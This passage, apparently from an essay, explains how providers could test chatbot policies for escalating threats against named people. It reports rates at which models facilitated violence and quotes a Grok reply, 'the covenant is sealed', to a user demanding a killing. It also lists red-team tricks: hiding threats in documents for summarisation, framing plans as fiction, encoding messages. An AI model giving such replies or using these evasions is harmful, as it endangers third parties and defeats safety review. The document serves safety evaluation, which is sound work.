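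GPT-5.4 facilitated violence in 0.7% of its replies to the relevant excerpts, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 6.0%. Grok 4.20 did so in 14.9%, about the same rate as the original chatbots. On a separate set of excerpts, GPT-5.4 discouraged violence in 51% of its replies, Claude Opus 4.7 in 16% and GPT-4o in 7%. Even an ideal model might score well below 100% on discouraging violence, because some messages in those excerpts may contain nothing to discourage.

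A few excerpts do concern a particular target. One user demanded a yes or no answer to whether a named woman must die (the researchers had changed her name). GPT-5.4 Nano answered no, refused to help with calls for a killing, and asked who she was. When another user demanded "Altman's blood", a Grok model replied that "the covenant is sealed". But each of the two violence scores relies on excerpts from only four users, so the differences between models could easily change with a larger sample.

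The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation, and it discouraged violence less often as the history grew. With 350 extra messages, it failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. A test that used only short excerpts would therefore make the model look safer than it is with someone like Neil.

A test of escalation would need matched controls, like those used in *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026). The study simulated 4,200 conversations with six chatbots. A language model played 30 invented characters, each in two versions, one distressed and deluded and the other only distressed. The last four of the 16 turns introduced self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm others. In those turns, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed the characters who were only distressed to help in 37.2% of its replies, but the deluded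 ones in only 8.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 showed no such drop.

When the researchers had the weaker models assess the user's distress before replying, the models recognised it in at least 88% of the final turns, with or without a delusion. Recognising a problem and acting on it therefore need separate tests. The same would be true for OpenAI, whose staff noticed Van Rootselaar's messages months before the attack.

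The models were much worse at recognising delusions. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 62% of the turns without a delusion as delusional, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the turns that contained one. A provider that relied on either model to tell Ruth from Helen would make many mistakes. Its error rate might be even higher than in this test, because none of the characters had a persecutory delusion and none of the controls was an accurate report of stalking.

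Tests on this scale need software to do the marking. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, checked whether language models can do it. They adapted 16 messages from published psychiatric cases, collected replies from four chatbots, and had two people mark each reply on seven yes-or-no questions. Of the three language models tested as markers, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed best with the human marks, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It matched the human marks perfectly on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help. A majority vote of the three models scored only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the delusion.

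Several of these messages involve danger to someone other than the user. One user says aliens have implanted impulses to kill the user's mother. Another believes a boss and colleagues are plotting murder, and thinks "direct action is needed now". In a practice message, a man believes his wife is poisoning his food, which is almost exactly what Neil believes about his sister.

None of the seven questions covers the mother's safety, and two of them could penalise a reply that protected her. The marking scheme treats any practical advice, other than to seek professional help, as a fault, so a chatbot would lose a mark for telling the user to spend the night elsewhere. It would also lose one for asking about the consequences of the belief, which might be how it found out that the mother was in the next room. The clinicians who advised on the scheme had a reason to penalise such questions, which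 can make a delusion stronger. But the scheme assesses only the user's welfare, which here conflicts with the mother's.

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) did include homicide in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*. They turned 18 reported cases of harm involving chatbots, three of them in the homicide category, into 2,160 scenarios, including one about an adult with persecutory thoughts about neighbours. Of the replies GPT-5-mini classified across all six kinds of harm, it rated 37% as making further harm more likely. It was given a description of each scenario but not the earlier conversation, so it could easily have missed a gradual change. The homicide scenarios also follow a theory in which people learn violence, come to justify it, and eventually build their identity around it. This theory fits Neil poorly because he is frightened of his sister.

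### OpenAI's rise from 27% to 92%

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an update had raised GPT-5's compliance with the company's standards from 27% to 92% on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the scores as 0.273 and 0.926, so other writers often round the second to 93%.

The improvement is probably real, but the first score was bound to be low because OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Unsatisfactory replies fell by about 90% on the automated test but by an estimated 65% in real conversations. Clinicians found 39% fewer unsatisfactory replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, which is older than the model used for the other two comparisons. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

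The addendum also includes a score for threatening harassment, which at least concerns people other than the user. The score rose only from 0.653 to 0.706. None of these figures measures whether OpenAI reviews or reports the right users.

### Cases that differ in one respect

A provider could test the decision to escalate by starting from the ten identical messages that Ruth, Helen and Sam sent about Martin. Testers would write several continuations that differ only in whether the belief is delusional, true or fictional, and whether the user appears to be planning an attack.

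| User | No sign of a plan | A plan to wait for Martin with a gun on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who is deluded | A careful reply | Human review, then the police |
| Helen, who is right about Martin | Help with her safety, and no contact with him | Human review, then the police, who should also hear about the tracker |
| Sam, who is writing a thriller | An ordinary reply | Human review if anything suggests that Martin is real |

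The comparisons reveal mistakes that an overall score would hide. If a policy leads to a report about Ruth but not Helen when neither has a plan, it is triggered by illness rather than danger. A policy that disregards Helen's plan because she is a victim would leave Martin unprotected. If Sam's finished chapter leads to a police visit, the policy fails to recognise fiction.

Testers should then repeat each case with the evidence either in one message or spread over several weeks, as Peart and colleagues did over 21 turns. They should also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the user's sex, dialect or language. If the policy escalates Neil's case but not the same case with a user named Nadia, it needs fixing.

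The test messages should also vary in how much self-doubt they express. A clinician advising Reese and colleagues objected to a draft message containing "I know that sounds hard to believe", because someone with psychosis would probably lack that self-doubt. Yet Peart and colleagues' psychosis messages include "i do know how it all sounds". Some users have this self-doubt and others don't, since people hold delusions with very different degrees of conviction.

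Most of the test should consist of conversations in which nothing is wrong. Peart and colleagues recommend including mild remarks that don't add up to a concern, because a model that becomes more alert may also start interrupting ordinary conversations. A test of an escalation policy would include thousands of conversations in which people complain about their siblings, ask for a relative's address, or joke about murdering a flatmate who never washes up.

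### Who decides what the right answer is

Three kinds of expert should label the cases. A clinician can judge whether Ruth seems ill, a threat assessor can judge whether she is preparing an attack, and a victim advocate can judge what a phone call to Martin might do to Helen. Each should work alone at first and see only what the provider would have known at the time, because an expert who knows that a user later killed someone is more likely to see warning signs in the user's messages.

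The experts should also answer separately for each step, because someone might favour human review of Neil's messages and oppose sending the police. Their agreement needs careful measurement, because simple percentages flatter people who are looking for something rare. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, the scale that Reese and colleagues used:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

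Suppose two threat assessors read the same 100 conversations and each would refer five to the police, but only two of the five are the same. They agree not to refer 92 others, so they agree on 94% of the conversations. If each had picked five at random, they would have agreed on 90.5% on average. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, which is poor for a decision that could get someone detained.

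Experts may well disagree about when to escalate. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because they gave different weight to safety, keeping the patient engaged, and culture. Training can reduce some of this disagreement, but some will remain because the cases are hard. A provider could treat a police referral as clearly right when all three kinds of expert support it and clearly wrong when none does. It should report the policy's decisions on the remaining cases separately rather than force the experts to agree.

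### Replaying past conversations

Invented cases can only test for dangers their writers thought of, so a provider could also replay stored conversations one message at a time and record when the policy would first have escalated each one. The sample should include users the provider referred to the police, users whom named people complained about, any known attackers, and a large random selection of everyone else. In Jane Doe's case, a replay would show whether the policy would have escalated her former boyfriend's chats when OpenAI restored his account, when he sent the report containing her full name, or only when she complained in November.

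Replaying an old transcript tests an escalation policy better than it tests a model's replies. If the model had answered Neil differently in the second week, he might have written something else in the third, and the transcript can't show what. But software can assess his messages without changing what he types next, so the replay becomes unreliable only after the company would have stepped in.

A test that replays old conversations has to reproduce the original conditions. When Moore and colleagues replayed their logs to GPT-4o, it facilitated harm in 6.7% of its replies, compared with 11.7% in the original transcripts, although GPT-4o had written most of those too. They expected some fall because they had deliberately chosen harmful conversations. They also suspected that the replay lacked some of what the original chatbots had, such as memories of other conversations. A provider can restore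 this, but it should be careful with famous cases. A model trained on news reports about Soelberg may recognise his messages and draw on what happened later.

### A silent trial

The provider could next run the policy on live conversations, logging its alerts without sending them. Hospitals test warning software this way before they let it interrupt doctors. The trial would show how many alerts reviewers would face each day and how many they would consider justified.

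To estimate how many dangers the policy misses, reviewers would also have to read some conversations it did not flag, especially those that came close to being flagged. This would intrude on the privacy of people who have given no cause for concern. The provider could ask for volunteers instead, although anyone planning an attack is unlikely to volunteer.

It would be wrong to log a credible murder plan and do nothing. The company's existing policy would therefore have to keep running during the trial, and trained staff would have to read the most serious new alerts within hours and act on them if necessary. Only the less certain cases would be logged without action, and those are the cases where a provider most needs to know whether a new threshold works well.

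### Trying to get an innocent person reported

A company can measure its accidental mistakes and still be easy to deceive. It should therefore pay outsiders to try to get an innocent person reported, with an invented police contact at the end of the process so that no real officer responds. They might try to:

1. open an account in someone else's name and type a murder plan into it;
2. write to the company as a worried relative and attach forged screenshots;
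3. pose as Martin and report Helen, using true details such as her anger and her interest in his shifts;
4. hide threats in a document and persuade a colleague to have the chatbot summarise it.

Testers should report how much effort each successful trick took, because one that works in ten minutes is much more dangerous than one that needs six weeks of consistent messages. After the company fixes a weakness, new testers should try again, because a fix can block known tricks without making the policy harder to fool with new ones.

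Other testers should play people who are planning an attack and want to avoid notice. They might describe the plan as a novel, encode their messages, or open a second account. Both exercises should be run together because fixing one problem can worsen the other. If reviewers dismiss every case in which the user mentions a novel, they will spare Sam a police visit but also miss attackers who use the same excuse.

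### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose a policy processes n harmless conversations and escalates none of them. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

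p ≈ 3/n

To show that a policy wrongly escalates fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, a provider needs to test it on about 300,000 harmless conversations without a single mistake, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. If the policy makes one mistake, the provider needs about 474,000. A perfect result on 7,400 conversations, the size of Peart and colleagues' study, would still be consistent with an error rate as high as about 1 in 2,500.

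Even a false escalation rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, that rate would produce 10,000 false escalations weekly. This might be tolerable if "escalation" meant a reviewer reading the messages, but it would be disastrous if it meant calling the police. A silent trial could confirm a much lower rate because it can cover hundreds of millions of conversations, and experts need to check only those the policy escalates, since no others can be false escalations. Checking only those conversations would not reveal dangers the policy missed.

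The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent of one another. Peart and colleagues ran each scenario 30 or 100 times per model, which is a good way to measure how much a model's replies vary but adds little about situations they did not write. If similar conversations come in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, then n conversations are worth roughly this many independent ones:

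n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

A provider might reach 300,000 conversations by running 1,000 scripts 300 times each. If ρ, the correlation between runs of the same script, is 0.1, those conversations provide about as much information as 9,700 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,200.

The same arithmetic applies to missed dangers, but there are far fewer cases to work from. A policy that catches all 30 attackers in a staged test could still miss one in ten.

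### Why violence is too rare to measure

The best evidence for an escalation policy would be that fewer named persons get hurt, but no realistic trial could detect this. Researchers would need to compare users under the policy with users under no policy. For a trial with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is about:

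7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of violence without and with the policy. Suppose one in 10,000 users who accuse a particular person would attack that person within a year, and the policy halves this rate. Each group would need about 470,000 such users, but in the worked example a provider with a billion users has only 70,000 of them in total. If the policy prevented one attack in twenty, each group would need about 61 million such users. Leaving credible threats unreported for the sake of a comparison group would also be indefensible.

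Researchers would therefore have to measure something more common. The experts' labels are one option, but they record only opinions about danger. Better signs include the user turning up at the named person's home, breaking a restraining order, or buying a weapon. Complaints from named persons and police findings from investigated referrals would also help.

A substitute measure can improve while the real outcome gets worse. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, but more of these patients died than of those given a placebo. Similarly, if an escalation policy leads the provider to close Neil's account, his messages about Joanne fall to zero, but she may be in just as much danger. The provider should therefore choose at least some measures that a ban cannot improve automatically, such as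 whether Neil approaches her.

### When an intervention prevents what it predicted

Judging an escalation policy by how many referred users go on to attack someone understates its accuracy, because the police prevent some attacks. Suppose a provider refers 100 users to the police, and 20 of them would attack someone if nobody intervened. If the police stop 15, only five attacks follow, and the policy appears to have been right 5% of the time rather than 20%.

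Software that learns from such results can become dangerous. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors had considered these patients so vulnerable that they often sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. An escalation model could similarly learn that naming a date and a place is a sign of safety if the police had always intervened when users did so.

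The bias can also run the other way. If a police visit provokes Neil into attacking Joanne, the records will show a correct prediction.

A provider can reduce both problems by comparing similar users who received different treatment. It could assign borderline cases to reviewers at random and compare users whose reviewers often escalate with users whose reviewers rarely do. Emanuel and colleagues' study of involuntary hospital admission used such differences between doctors. When experts consider two steps equally reasonable, such as contacting a crisis team or having the chatbot ask about safety, the provider could also choose between them at random. Neither method would justify leaving a credible threat to kill someone unreported.

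### What happens after a referral

Providers and police forces could rehearse referrals with invented cases. They would time each stage, from the first flag to an officer reading the file, and check whether the file contained both sides of the conversation. They would also check whether the officer contacted the named person or only the user. A rehearsal might show where delays are likely, such as the one between March and May in the Florida case.

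Independent researchers should later follow up real cases, including those the police dismissed. They could ask users whether the referral led them to lose a job, a home or contact with their children, and ask named people whether it made them safer. They should approach only named people who already know about the referral, because it would be very distressing to learn from a research interview that your brother had accused you of poisoning him.

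### What a provider should publish

| What to publish | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The rule for each step, with the date of every change | Which rule applied when the company made a particular decision |
| Numbers of users flagged, reviewed and referred, and how many had accused an identifiable person | How much each stage filters out, and how often a named person is involved |
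| Typical and longest waits between stages | Whether help could arrive in time |
| Test sizes, errors, upper bounds and agreement among experts | Whether a low error rate comes from a good policy or a small test |
| Error rates by language and country, and for users reporting abuse | Whether the policy wrongly reports some groups more often |
| What the police found and did, including "unknown" | Roughly how often referrals were justified |
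| Detentions, injuries and successful appeals | What false alarms cost |
| Known attacks by users whom the company did not refer | Which dangers the policy misses |

The company does not have to publish the exact phrases or patterns that trigger an alert, since publishing them would help attackers avoid them. It may also have to combine figures for small places, where reporting one referral and one detention could identify a person to the whole town.

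Published totals can still mislead, because the company decides what counts as a flag, a review or a justified referral. Independent auditors should therefore choose and read a sample of the conversations, under strict confidentiality. The sample should include cases where staff wanted to report a user and managers decided against it.
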